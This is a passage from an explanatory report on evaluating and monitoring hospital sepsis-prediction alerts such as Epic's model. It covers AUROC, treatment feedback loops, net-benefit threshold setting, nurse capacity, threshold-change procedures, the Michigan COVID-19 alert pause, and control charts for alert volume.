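The two sides also counted different cases as sepsis. The model's score for ranking patients was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance, while Epic's documents gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Singh told Malcom that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its billing-code definition of sepsis was imprecise. A hospital reading a vendor's accuracy figure should therefore first ask how the vendor decided who had sepsis and when.

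These results apply to the version then in use. Its successor has done better in the evidence so far. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients in 2023–2025, choosing for each the threshold that caught 60% of cases. Positive predictive value was 7% to 14% for the old model and 13% to 26% for the new one, depending on the hospital. Because the researchers chose the 60% in advance, it doesn't show that sensitivity has risen from 33%.

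The newer figures also leave out some missed cases. Epic advises against relying on the new model's scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the remaining cases, which falls to about 42% of all cases if the excluded patients are counted as missed. A hospital should know about these patients, although the 42% probably understates the tool's value because staff may have recognised many of them on arrival.

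### Alerts that come after staff have noticed

An alert can be correct but give the doctor no new information. Kamran and colleagues tested how much of the first model's apparent accuracy came from such alerts. They measured its accuracy three times on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan from 2018–2020, 3,766 of them with sepsis, discarding more of the later scores each time. The strictest test used only scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria and before staff first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

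| Scores included | Ranking measure | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.87 means the model ranks such pairs correctly 87% of the time, and 0.47 is slightly worse than chance.

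At the hospital's threshold, the model found 79% of cases over the whole stay, counting scores from after sepsis had begun. The 0.87 is easily confused with this share. The University of Michigan's news release about the study, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, described the 0.87 as the AI correctly identifying a high-risk patient 87% of the time.

A tool's AUROC doesn't depend on the alert threshold, even though the threshold determines how many cases the alert finds. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 20 and 5, and three patients without it score 10, 3 and 2. There are six ways to pair a patient who has sepsis with one who doesn't. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of those pairs, so the AUROC is 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83. The alert finds neither patient with sepsis at a threshold of 25, one at 15, and both at 4.

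The model did much better late in the stay because some of its inputs reflect what staff already suspect. Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics for patients they think may have an infection, and a model that uses those orders raises those patients' scores. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria.

The AUROC of 0.47 may somewhat understate the model's performance. The model has fewer results to work with early in a stay, so part of the drop could come from a lack of data. Staff also order lactate tests for reasons other than suspected sepsis, and lactate was the first sign of treatment in nearly half the cases. When Kamran and colleagues discarded only the scores that followed an order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUROC was 0.55, still close to chance.

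Epic's revised model seems to depend less on what staff have already done. In the four health systems, its AUROC fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90 under a similar test. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues discarded scores generated after a blood culture or antibiotic order. AUROC did not drop under Sepsis-3 or the surveillance definition, and it dropped slightly under the quality-reporting definition. Discarding scores generated after the first lactate order, however, lowered the Sepsis-3 AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75.

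A hospital counting its own alerts can separate the true alerts that came before the first sign of treatment from those that came after. A combined total doesn't show whether the tool is finding patients or only confirming what doctors have just recorded.

### When a useful alert looks like a failing one

Treatment can also make an alert look worse than it is. If a nurse responds to an alert, the doctor gives antibiotics, and the patient never deteriorates, a reviewer will count the alert as a false alarm because the record shows no deterioration.

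Suppose staff on the hypothetical ward respond well and prevent deterioration in 10 of the 25 patients with a true alert. The model gives the same scores to the same patients in both columns below.

| | Staff take no action | Staff prevent 10 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent true alerts | 25 | 15 |
| Apparent false alarms | 75 | 85 |
| Missed cases | 25 | 25 |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 25% | 15% |
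| Apparent sensitivity | 25 ÷ 50 = 50% | 15 ÷ 40 = 38% |

A committee that saw only these percentages might conclude that the model's performance had declined and withdraw it while it was sparing 10 in every 1,000 patients.

In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated how large this effect could become, using a published model with an AUROC of 0.86 and its real patient records. They increased both the share of flagged patients whom staff treated and the share of bad outcomes that treatment prevented. As both approached 100%, the apparent AUROC fell to 0.24, because almost all the patients who still had a bad outcome were ones the model had scored as low risk. No hospital has treatments that good, so 0.24 is an extreme case, but the apparent AUROC is also too low when these rates are lower.

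With sepsis, the count can also be distorted in the opposite direction. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient who doesn't need them, and those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition. If the patient also has organ failure from another cause, an automatic count will record the alert as true. Wong and colleagues raise this possibility about their own results, but they found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new model went live, which suggests that the effect was small there.

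*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients after launch and still score well on how it ranks them by risk. For example, if staff treat a patient less vigorously because a model predicts that he will die, his death makes the prediction look accurate.

### Can a hospital correct for treatment?

The simplest correction is to drop every treated patient and measure the model on the rest. Feng (2022) explains that this misleads because untreated patients mostly have low scores, and which patients go untreated shifts as clinicians' trust in the model changes. A hospital that monitors only this group can receive a statistical warning that the model has changed when it hasn't.

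Ansari, Admon, Brittany Baur and Singh had already described this problem in *Challenges in the Postmarket Surveillance of Clinical Prediction Models* (NEJM AI, 2025). Withholding the model's output for some randomly chosen patients gives the cleanest answer. The model still scores these patients, but staff care for them as they would without the tool, and the hospital compares the scores with what happens. Alerts then can't prompt treatment that prevents the predicted outcome and makes a correct warning look like a false alarm.

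The ethical problem with withholding alerts is that it can harm the same patients who provide the information. If the ward withholds alerts for one patient in ten, it withholds about 10 alerts per 1,000 admissions, of which 2 or 3 would have been correct. To observe 25 correct but withheld alerts, it needs 10,000 admissions. If staff can prevent deterioration in 40% of patients after a correct alert, 10 of those 25 patients deteriorate because their alerts were withheld. Ansari and colleagues add that once clinicians rely on a tool, patients without it may also unfairly get less attention.

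Withholding an alert does almost no harm if the alert doesn't help anyone, but a hospital that hasn't yet shown a benefit can't tell whether its alert helps. Withholding is easiest to defend at that stage, for a fixed period and with approval from an ethics committee. It is much harder to defend as a permanent way to monitor an alert that a trial has shown to save lives. In either case, staff need to know that alerts are being withheld, or they may take the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient is safe.

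Other remedies avoid this drawback but give less certain answers. A hospital can monitor outcomes such as the death rate, but these may stay flat because staff ignore a good model or because no treatment works, and they may improve for unrelated reasons, such as the end of winter. A developer can add treatment to the model as an input, but because doctors treat the sickest patients, the model tends to predict a higher risk for treated patients even when treatment has lowered their actual risk.

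*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes models that estimate what would happen to a patient under a particular treatment plan. These models may be less affected by feedback loops, but a hospital can't use them to check a different model it has already bought.

Ansari and colleagues propose to estimate how many cases the alert prevented and add them back. Their method multiplies the share of patients treated by the effect of treatment, once for the period before launch and once for the period after, and takes the difference. Suppose staff on the ward treat 25 more patients per 1,000 than before, and treatment prevents deterioration in 40% of them. The alert has then prevented 10 cases, and the hospital can correct its figures:

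- Positive predictive value: (15 + 10) ÷ 100 = 25%
- Sensitivity: 1 − 25 ÷ (40 + 10) = 50%

Both match the model's real performance. But if the hospital wrongly believed that treatment worked in only 20% of patients, it would add back 5 cases and get a positive predictive value of 20%. The true effect of treatment is hard to estimate because treated and untreated patients differ in ways the record doesn't fully capture. The method also works only for models that make one prediction per patient, and a sepsis model makes a new one every 15 minutes. So far the method has worked in simulations reported in a preprint, and it isn't ready for hospitals to use on sepsis alerts.

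A hospital can now estimate its number of missed cases by having reviewers check a random sample of patients who had no alert. As long as the model affects care only through its alerts, it doesn't change what happens to these patients, so it distorts neither this estimate nor the share of them who deteriorate. Apparent sensitivity can still fall, because a patient whose deterioration was prevented by treatment no longer counts as a correct alert. A committee should therefore look at the number of missed cases as well as sensitivity.

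### Silent running as a measuring method

A hospital can run a model silently before launch, so that staff don't see its scores and can't react to them. This gives the hospital most of the benefit of withholding outputs without taking an alert away from anyone. Dutta and colleagues evaluated Epic's revised model this way from March to August 2024, before deciding whether to use it.

A test on old records can't fully replace a silent phase. An old record may list a blood result under the time when the nurse drew the sample, although the model would not have received the result until an hour later. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of AI for predicting sepsis after surgery, lists real-time data availability, technical reliability and the number of alerts among the things that a silent phase can test.

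Ordinary care still affects the counts when a model runs silently, with its alerts hidden from staff. The model may correctly flag a patient whom doctors have already begun to treat, and the hospital will count a false alarm when he recovers. A silent run also doesn't show how staff would respond to alerts. A model that finds 60% of cases silently may help nobody if the nurses who receive its alerts are too busy to read them.

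Once staff depend on a model's alerts, it is difficult to hide them and run the model silently. The four health systems in the 2026 study could not run both versions of Epic's model silently because they relied on sepsis alerts for patient care. A hospital that expects an update can at least run the new version silently while staff still use the old one. The hospital then has scores from both versions for the same patients, although alerts from the old version will have influenced some of the outcomes.

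### Why an override doesn't prove a false alarm

Overrides are an unreliable count of false alarms, because an override is a decision about what to do next, and staff can have good reasons to decline a true alert. They may already be treating the patient, as they were for most of the patients whose signs of sepsis Ochsner's nurses confirmed. Overrides are still easier to use than outcomes, which are hard to interpret, because the software records every override and a report can be ready the same day.

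Suppose staff on the hypothetical ward override 70 of the 100 alerts at the high threshold.

| | Patient deteriorated | Patient did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff followed the alert | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Staff overrode the alert | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

If a model issues 100 alerts, 25 of them true, and staff override 70, a hospital that treats every override as a false alarm will put the positive predictive value at 30%. This is close to the true 25% only by coincidence, because two kinds of error nearly cancel out. The hospital has counted 10 true alerts as false and 15 false alarms as true, misclassifying a quarter of the alerts. On a ward where tired staff override 95 of 100 alerts, the same method would give 5% for the same model.

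Reviewers should examine the 10 overridden true alerts, starting with the recorded reasons. If staff were already treating 6 of these patients, the alerts were correct but late, and the hospital may need to change their timing or exclude patients on treatment. If staff judged that the other 4 didn't have the condition, a reviewer should check what staff could have known at the time. A patient may have looked well and worsened the next day, or may have had clear signs that nobody examined. In the log, all 10 look the same as the 60 correct overrides.

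## How should an alert threshold be set and changed?

A hospital that has counted its false alarms and missed cases still has to decide how many more of one it will accept to reduce the other. On the hypothetical ward, moving from the high threshold to the low one finds 15 more patients who deteriorate and adds 185 false alarms. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm a false alarm does and how much good an early warning does, which more counting won't show.

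### Putting a price on false alarms

Net benefit turns that judgment into a number. For n patients:

Net benefit = true alerts ÷ n − (false alerts ÷ n) × p ÷ (1 − p)

Here p is the lowest risk at which acting on an alert is worthwhile. If staff would check up to ten patients to find one who is deteriorating, p is 10%. Then p ÷ (1 − p) is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel out one true alert. If they would check up to 20, p is 5% and 19 false alarms cancel out one true alert.

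| | p = 10% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 0.025 − 0.075 × 1/9 = 0.017 | 0.025 − 0.075 × 1/19 = 0.021 |
| Low threshold | 0.040 − 0.260 × 1/9 = 0.011 | 0.040 − 0.260 × 1/19 = 0.026 |
| Alert for everyone | 0.050 − 0.950 × 1/9 = −0.056 | 0.050 − 0.950 × 1/19 = 0 |

A net benefit of 0.017 is equivalent to 17 true alerts per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. The high alert threshold has the greater net benefit at a threshold probability of 10%, and the low one does at 5%. Their net benefits are equal at 7.5%, where finding one more case justifies about 12 more false alarms.

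The tie is at 7.5% because 200 patients have scores between the two thresholds, and 15 of them deteriorate. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if the risk in that group is above p. A committee can easily go wrong here by looking at positive predictive value, which averages these 200 added patients with the 100 highest scorers, 25% of whom deteriorate. At the low threshold the average is 13%, which passes a 10% standard even though only 7.5% of the added patients deteriorate.

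Choosing between real thresholds can be harder. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists results for Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts intensive care transfer or death. In one study, a threshold of 41 caught 50% of cases with a positive predictive value of 6%, and a threshold of 54 caught 24% with a positive predictive value of 14%. Those figures imply very roughly 20 extra false alarms for each extra case caught at the lower threshold, so the lower threshold would be better at a p of 3% but worse at 10%.

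To set the alert threshold, someone has to look up past patients with each score and find the score at which the share who developed sepsis reaches p. The hospital can't use p itself as the threshold because Epic's sepsis score is not a percentage risk.

Some statistical rules choose a threshold without a stated p, but they still imply one. The Youden index gives equal weight to sensitivity and specificity, the share of patients without the condition who get no alert. This is equivalent to setting p to the share of all patients who have the condition. At Mass General Brigham, where 2.9% of visits involved sepsis, using the rule would mean accepting 33 false alarms to catch one more case. Dutta and colleagues report a threshold of 9 chosen by a rule of this type. It caught 82% of cases but also flagged 19% of the patients without sepsis. That works out to about 250 flagged patients a day across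 the nine hospitals.

### Who is entitled to choose p?

In *Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score*, Watson, Boulitsakis Logothetis and colleagues (2024) built models to predict deterioration in emergency patients at a hospital in Salford, England. They declined to recommend a threshold because the choice also requires clinical, operational and ethical judgment. They plotted the number of daily alerts at each level of sensitivity, and compared the models' net benefit with that of treating everyone, treating no one and using the existing early warning score. Hospitals could ask their own data scientists for the same charts.

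Data scientists can calculate the consequences of each threshold but have no special authority to choose one. A vendor knows how the model works but not how the ward will respond to its alerts. Nurses know what work a false alarm interrupts, and doctors know what a few hours' delay can do to a patient. Patients are harmed by both false alarms and missed cases, so they should be represented too.

The people choosing p should first agree on what staff will do in response to an alert. A quick look by a nurse justifies a lower p than a course of antibiotics does. Epic's advice to use a higher threshold for ward staff than for a rapid response team follows the same logic.

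They don't have to agree on an exact figure. If everyone's answer falls between 8% and 12%, the high threshold is better across that whole range and they don't need to discuss it further. If the answers run from 5% to 10%, the disagreement affects which threshold is better, and the committee should settle it openly and record why.

### What the formula leaves out

Net benefit counts every true alert in full, whether or not anyone responds. If alert fatigue means staff act on 80% of alerts at the high threshold but only 50% at the low one, they reach 20 deteriorating patients at either threshold. But they respond to 130 false alarms at the low threshold and 60 at the high one. The high threshold is then better even at a p of 5%, where the formula favoured the low one.

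The formula also gives an alert that arrives ten minutes before sepsis, or after a doctor has ordered antibiotics, the same weight as one that arrives the previous evening. At Mass General Brigham, with a threshold of 9, half of the true alerts came at least 3.4 hours before sepsis, but a quarter came less than an hour before. A hospital can instead count only alerts that left enough time to act and gave staff new information.

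### Can the ward answer the alerts?

The formula can also produce a threshold that generates more alerts than the ward's staff can handle. A capacity check calculates the number of alerts per nurse per shift by dividing the total number of alerts by the number of shifts, then by the number of nurses on each shift.

If the ward admits its 1,000 patients over 100 days, that period contains 200 twelve-hour shifts. The table assumes eight nurses per shift, an average of four alerts per alerted patient, and 15 minutes to answer each alert.

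| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Total alerts | 400 | 1,200 |
| Alerts per shift | 2 | 6 |
| Alerts per nurse per shift | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Nursing time per shift | 30 minutes | 90 minutes |

A ward that can spare two hours of nursing time per shift could manage either threshold on average. But Wong and colleagues found that alerts cluster soon after admission, so they peak when nurses are already busy with new patients. Twelve alerts in one shift would take three hours of nursing time. The hospital should therefore check its busiest shifts, especially at night, as well as the average.

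It should also count alerts, because counting only alerted patients understates the work. In the same study, a hospital would have had to handle or mute 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis arising in the next 12 hours. Over a whole stay, the figure was 4 to 8.

If the ward fails the check, the hospital could raise the threshold, or it could keep the 15 extra cases by removing duplicate alerts, sending alerts to a dedicated nurse or adding staff. Capacity can also fall suddenly. In Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh says that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many alerts, and that standards should reflect local constraints.

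### One threshold for several hospitals

A single threshold may not suit every hospital in a group, even though it is simpler to manage. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction*, tested Epic's sepsis model on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals in one network between January 2020 and June 2022. According to Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other illness in sicker patients.

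Patel and colleagues obtained figures for each of the nine hospitals. The AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the two where fewer than 5% did. The pattern is much weaker among the other five, where one hospital with a sepsis rate of 6.5% had an AUROC of 0.60 and another with a rate of 8.2% had 0.70. Nine hospitals are too few to show which characteristic explains the differences in AUROC.

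No threshold would have made the model useful at the hospital with an AUROC of 0.54, because the model ranked patients there little better than chance. A group that compared only positive predictive values could mistake this hospital, where the model performed worst, for one of the best sites, because positive predictive value also depends on how common sepsis is. Alerts sent at random would be right about 12% of the time there, but only 4% of the time at the hospital with the least sepsis.

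Epic's revised model ranks patients better, but a shared threshold is still a problem. As described earlier, the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across four health systems. With a shared sensitivity target, false alarm rates would still differ. To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan would have raised false alarms for 17% of patients without sepsis, and MetroHealth in Cleveland for 4%. A group that wants consistency could agree on one p, so that a false alarm carries the same weight everywhere, and let each hospital find the score that matches that p.

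### A deployment threshold is a different thing

Mikkelsen (2026), in *Deriving a Deployment Threshold for Benefit and Harm in Clinical AI*, also argues for local measurement, but studied software that searches clinical records for relevant passages. The threshold in the title isn't an alert score. A mathematical correction to the search improved results in 6 of 13 versions of the software and worsened them in 7.

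When the correction helped, it raised a measure of search quality by 0.0757 on average, and when it hurt, it lowered the measure by 0.0766. Applying it everywhere is therefore worthwhile only if it helps in more than 0.0766 ÷ (0.0757 + 0.0766) = 50% of places. The formula for p has the same form, with the harm of a false alert divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of a true alert.

When a hospital sets an alert threshold, the ratio of harm to benefit matters far more than the total stakes. Mikkelsen varied the money at stake widely, and the threshold stayed at 50%. Valuing a gain at four times an equal loss lowered the threshold to 20%, and valuing it at a quarter of the loss raised the threshold to 80%. An estimate of what sepsis costs a hospital each year won't help a committee choose the threshold unless the committee also has an estimate of what false alarms cost.

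The study also shows that a small local test can mislead. With samples of 10 documents, the test approved a harmful correction about two-thirds of the time, compared with about 3% with 75 documents. The study measured search results rather than patient outcomes, and its sample sizes don't apply to patients. If a committee used the study's 50% as its value of p, it would be treating the harm of one false alarm as equal to the benefit of one detected case, which few clinicians would accept for sepsis.

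### Few false alarms and a separate safety net

A hospital can set a high threshold and use other rules to catch some of the patients it misses. *Implementation of an opioid use disorder (OUD) machine-learning phenotype in real-time* (Li, Iscoe and colleagues, 2026) describes this design in three American emergency departments. The model identifies patients who may be addicted to opioids, so that staff can consider them for the ADAPT trial and offer buprenorphine, which treats the addiction.

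The team chose a threshold to limit false alarms because it had limited staff to review patients and worried about alert fatigue. Regardless of the model's result, an alert also appears if the patient's complaint suggests opioid use, an ambulance crew gave naloxone to reverse an overdose, or a nurse records a withdrawal score above 7.

Doctors who didn't know the model's predictions reviewed 217 charts. They found the disorder in 92 of 103 flagged patients and 5 of 114 unflagged ones. Because the model leaves about 97% of visits unflagged, even that low rate among unflagged patients adds up to many missed cases. Li and colleagues estimate that the model catches only 40% of cases, with an interval from 24% to 64%, and produces about 77 alerts a day. In every 1,000 visits, it gives about 29 true alerts and 3 or 4 false ones, and misses about 42 cases.

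The team may have given too much weight to avoiding false alarms. In a test on past records, lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.25 would have found about 130 more patients and raised about 50 more false alarms. In practice there would be more false alarms for each additional patient found, because patients with the disorder were more common in the test data and the test counted only those with a long history of diagnosis codes. The ratio is still far below the 12 false alarms per case on the hypothetical ward.

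Li and colleagues don't report how many of the missed patients the extra rules catch. The rules look for signs that staff would often notice anyway. Both the model and the rules could miss a patient with little medical history who comes in with a broken wrist. The trial has no results yet, so it is unknown whether the alerts lead to more treatment.

This design suits opioid addiction better than sepsis, because a patient whose addiction is missed today may be found at the next visit, while a patient with sepsis may not survive until then. It could still work on a ward if the extra rule adds few false alarms for each case it finds. Suppose the hypothetical ward keeps its high threshold and adds a rule, based on the vital signs nurses already record, that finds 8 of the 25 cases the threshold misses, with 40 more false alarms. At 5 false alarms per extra case, the combination has a higher net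 benefit than either threshold alone at both values of p.

### Different thresholds for units and patient groups

A unit may need its own threshold if the same score means a different risk there. A fast pulse and a raised temperature are common after surgery, so a score of 30 might mean a 4% risk of sepsis on a surgical ward and a 10% risk on a medical one. If p is 7%, the hospital should alert at that score only on the medical ward. A higher rate of sepsis alone does not justify a separate threshold. If a score of 30 means a 10% risk on both wards, the same threshold suits both, and the ward with more sepsis gets more alerts.

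A unit may also need a different p because its staff respond to alerts differently. An intensive care nurse who already watches two patients closely gains less from an alert than a ward nurse who has eight patients.

Models perform differently across units. In a study by Dutta and colleagues, the AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) compared nine services in one hospital. In the emergency department, 95% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, compared with 38% in intensive care. Differences in patient numbers could explain part of this gap. The machine learning models performed more consistently across services than rule-based scores did, so there may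 be more reason to set separate thresholds for rule-based scores.

Setting separate thresholds for each unit has drawbacks. A ward with ten sepsis cases a year has too little data to set its own threshold and should share one with similar wards. The hospital also has to prevent patients from losing an alert when they transfer between units, for example by keeping the alert active for a day.

Setting separate thresholds for groups such as men and women needs more care. In the example discussed under California's SB 503, the tool, set at the high threshold, alerted for 60% of the men who deteriorated but only 40% of the women who did. If women are in more danger than men with the same score, the score is wrong for women, and correcting the model is better than adding a second threshold. If the score is right for both, a lower threshold for women would catch more of those who deteriorate, but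 it would also trigger alerts for some women at lower risk than some men who get no alert. The hospital would have to choose between detecting the same share of cases in both groups and alerting at the same level of risk, and it should take legal advice before using sex or race in the rule.

Published fairness checks may not reveal a gap in sensitivity between groups at the alert threshold. Wong and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those linked to how common sepsis was. But they compared scores and AUROC, and two groups can have the same AUROC but very different sensitivity at the same threshold.

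### A procedure for changing the threshold

The steps below assume that the hypothetical ward wants to move from the low threshold to the high one.

1. **Write down the reason.** "Night staff can't answer all the alerts" gives the committee something to check and may point to another remedy, such as fewer repeats. Amusa and colleagues note that many published accounts of deployed models omit how the threshold was chosen, so hospitals have few examples to copy.

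2. **Replay recent local data.** The model owner applies both thresholds to six to twelve months of stored scores from the current version of the model, with a chart review to estimate missed cases. The result should state the price plainly: 185 fewer false alarms and 15 more missed cases per 1,000 patients. It should also give net benefit at the agreed p and alerts per nurse on busy shifts.

3. **Split the results by unit and patient group.** Overall figures can flatter a model. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. The overall figure included the many emergency patients who went home, very few of whom had sepsis.

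4. **Compare the thresholds silently.** For a few weeks, staff see alerts at the current threshold while the software records what the new one would do. A ward that wants a lower threshold can see how often staff found the extra patients without help. A ward that wants a higher one can't, because alerts are already influencing those patients' care, so reviewers should check whether staff had acted before each alert. Four weeks would include only about four cases between the two thresholds, which is enough to test alert numbers but too few to estimate missed cases.

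5. **Get approval.** The approvers should include someone outside the ward who has seen the estimate of missed cases. To avoid a meeting for every small adjustment, the committee can approve a range in advance.

6. **Keep a dated record.** It should give the old and new values, the model version, the time of the change, the approvers and the expected results. Kelly (2026) proposes that health systems treat trust in a tool as a few testable promises, each with required evidence, someone to verify it and a breach condition that triggers action. Here, the promise could be no more than 15 extra missed cases per 1,000 patients.

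7. **Set a review date.** A threshold can become unsuitable even if nobody touches it. *Validation is not enough* (2026) followed four clinical AI systems for 18 to 24 months and found that their behaviour changed although their thresholds stayed the same. The ward might schedule a first review after three months, and an earlier one if the vendor updates the model.

8. **Prepare a way back.** The hospital should decide in advance what result would restore the old threshold and who can restore it at night. It should also keep storing scores and outcomes for the patients between the two thresholds. They no longer trigger alerts, and without their records nobody can tell whether the ward should go back.

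## When should alerts be paused at once?

The procedure for changing a threshold takes weeks, but some problems need a decision the same day. The best-documented example is the University of Michigan's pause of its sepsis alerts in April 2020, although the published record has gaps.

### What happened at Michigan

The hospital was using the first version of Epic's sepsis model when it admitted its first COVID-19 patients. Nurses soon reported a large rise in alerts. Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's Clinical Intelligence Committee, told Michigan Medicine's news service that alerts had reached levels that "felt untenable". According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after that first admission.

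According to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter that Singh co-wrote, the committee decided to pause the alerts. Singh says that the nurses' reports led to the pause. Those reports also prompted the published count of alerts, which came later.

The alerts seem to have returned, although the letter says the committee chose to "decommission" the model. When the count came out in November 2021, Singh said Michigan Medicine uses an alert threshold of 6 for inpatients. Other hospitals can learn from Michigan how quickly alerts can be paused, but not how to end a pause, because none of these accounts explains what staff relied on during the pause, who restarted the alerts or what the hospital checked first.

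### More alerts, but not necessarily worse ones

The count covered 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan, with a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day. It compared a week shortly before the first COVID-19 case with a week shortly after.

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
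| Share of patients alerted each day | 9% | 21% | More than doubled |

The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This would raise the share of patients with an alert even if the model worked as well as before, but it can't explain the whole increase. Even if none of the 3,525 absent patients would have triggered an alert, the remaining 6,634 would have produced only 953 alerts a day, or 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker new patients, from the model's errors on COVID-19 cases, or from both.

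The study can't separate these causes because it didn't check which patients had sepsis, but the letter calls the alerts spurious and says that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. That is plausible, since Epic had built the model on patients from before the pandemic. But COVID-19 can cause sepsis, and more than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many of the extra alerts may have been for people in real danger.

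Even an accurate sepsis alert may not have helped patients with a viral infection. Many hospitals built their sepsis protocols around bacterial infection, and antibiotics don't treat viruses. Michigan could justify its pause without showing that accuracy had fallen, because its nurses had more alerts than they could manage and the recommended response often didn't fit the illness.

Michigan paused its alerts to relieve overload, but that reason would not have applied everywhere. The share of patients with an alert generally rose at larger hospitals, but the change varied more among smaller ones, so a hospital that paused its alerts only because Michigan did might have had no overload to relieve.

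### Loud and silent failures

Michigan's nurses noticed the problem because it gave them more work. When an alert stops appearing, staff have less work and may notice nothing.

*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examines four alert failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The alerts were simple rules, such as a reminder to order a test, and the hospital had built the record system itself. The researchers estimated how many alerts were missing or surplus by comparing the actual number with the number expected from normal periods.

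| Alert | What went wrong | Estimated effect | How people found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on the heart drug amiodarone | The drug's internal code changed and nobody updated the alert | 9,774 missing alerts in just over three years | By chance, when a researcher demonstrated the system |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added conditions on sex and smoking but left them blank, so the rule could never apply | 176,708 missing alerts in 850 days | Researchers graphed all 201 active alerts, by which time this one had resumed |
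| All reminders | A software upgrade contained an error | 859,182 extra alerts in a few days | Many users complained immediately |
| Drugs such as aspirin for heart disease | A drug classification service failed after a server restart | 69,592 extra alerts in 19 days | Users complained almost immediately, but the cause took weeks to find |

The same alert can appear several times for one patient, so the number of patients affected was smaller than these totals. According to the paper's methods section, alert counts revealed three of the failures, but according to its case descriptions, users reported two of those three.

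Extra alerts can be obviously absurd. After the upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy showed suggestions for a mammogram and a cholesterol test. The amiodarone failure was much harder to see. Patients already on the drug kept the old code and still triggered the alert, and new patients weren't due for one until they had taken the drug for a year. The number of alerts therefore didn't fall in the first year, and then fell slowly.

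The lead alert also shows why a hospital needs reliable records of changes. The manual log listed no edits to the rule since 2006, and a software fault had damaged the automatic log, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened. Somebody had later removed the faulty conditions without recording that either.

These failures all happened at one hospital, but they don't seem unusual. Of 29 chief medical information officers who answered a survey by Wright and colleagues, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, and only six from reviewing reports on how alerts were performing. The respondents volunteered through a mailing list, so the survey can't show how common malfunctions are. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) later described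 nine more cases from a range of organisations, some with false alerts and some with missing ones.

A prediction model's failure can be even harder to notice than a rule's. If blood results stop arriving, a model may keep producing scores from the remaining data, but the scores may be slightly too low. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, describe a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly got worse when its data came from a new record system, which stored the same measurements slightly differently.

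### Monitoring alert volume with a control chart

A hospital that relies on complaints will hear about the loud failures and miss many of the silent ones. A control chart can catch both. It is a graph of a number over time, with limits that mark how much the number normally varies. The weekly figures from the 24 hospitals are enough to make one:

1. **Calculate a baseline.** In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the hospitals averaged 921 alerts a day.
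2. **Set the limits.** The daily figure changed by an average of 33 from one week to the next. A standard formula multiplies this change by 2.66, which gives about 89. The limits lie that far above and below the baseline, at roughly 830 and 1,010.
3. **Watch for a signal.** A week outside the limits is unlikely to be ordinary variation.
4. **Investigate.** The signal means that something has changed, and someone has to find out what.

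The table also includes a second chart, made the same way, for the share of patients with an alert. Its limits are 8.2% and 9.9%.

| Week after the first case | Alerts per day | Signal? | Share alerted | Signal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 921 | No | 9.4% | No |
| Second | 911 | No | 10.6% | Yes |
| Third | 1,042 | Yes | 15.2% | Yes |
| Fourth | 1,363 | Yes | 20.5% | Yes |

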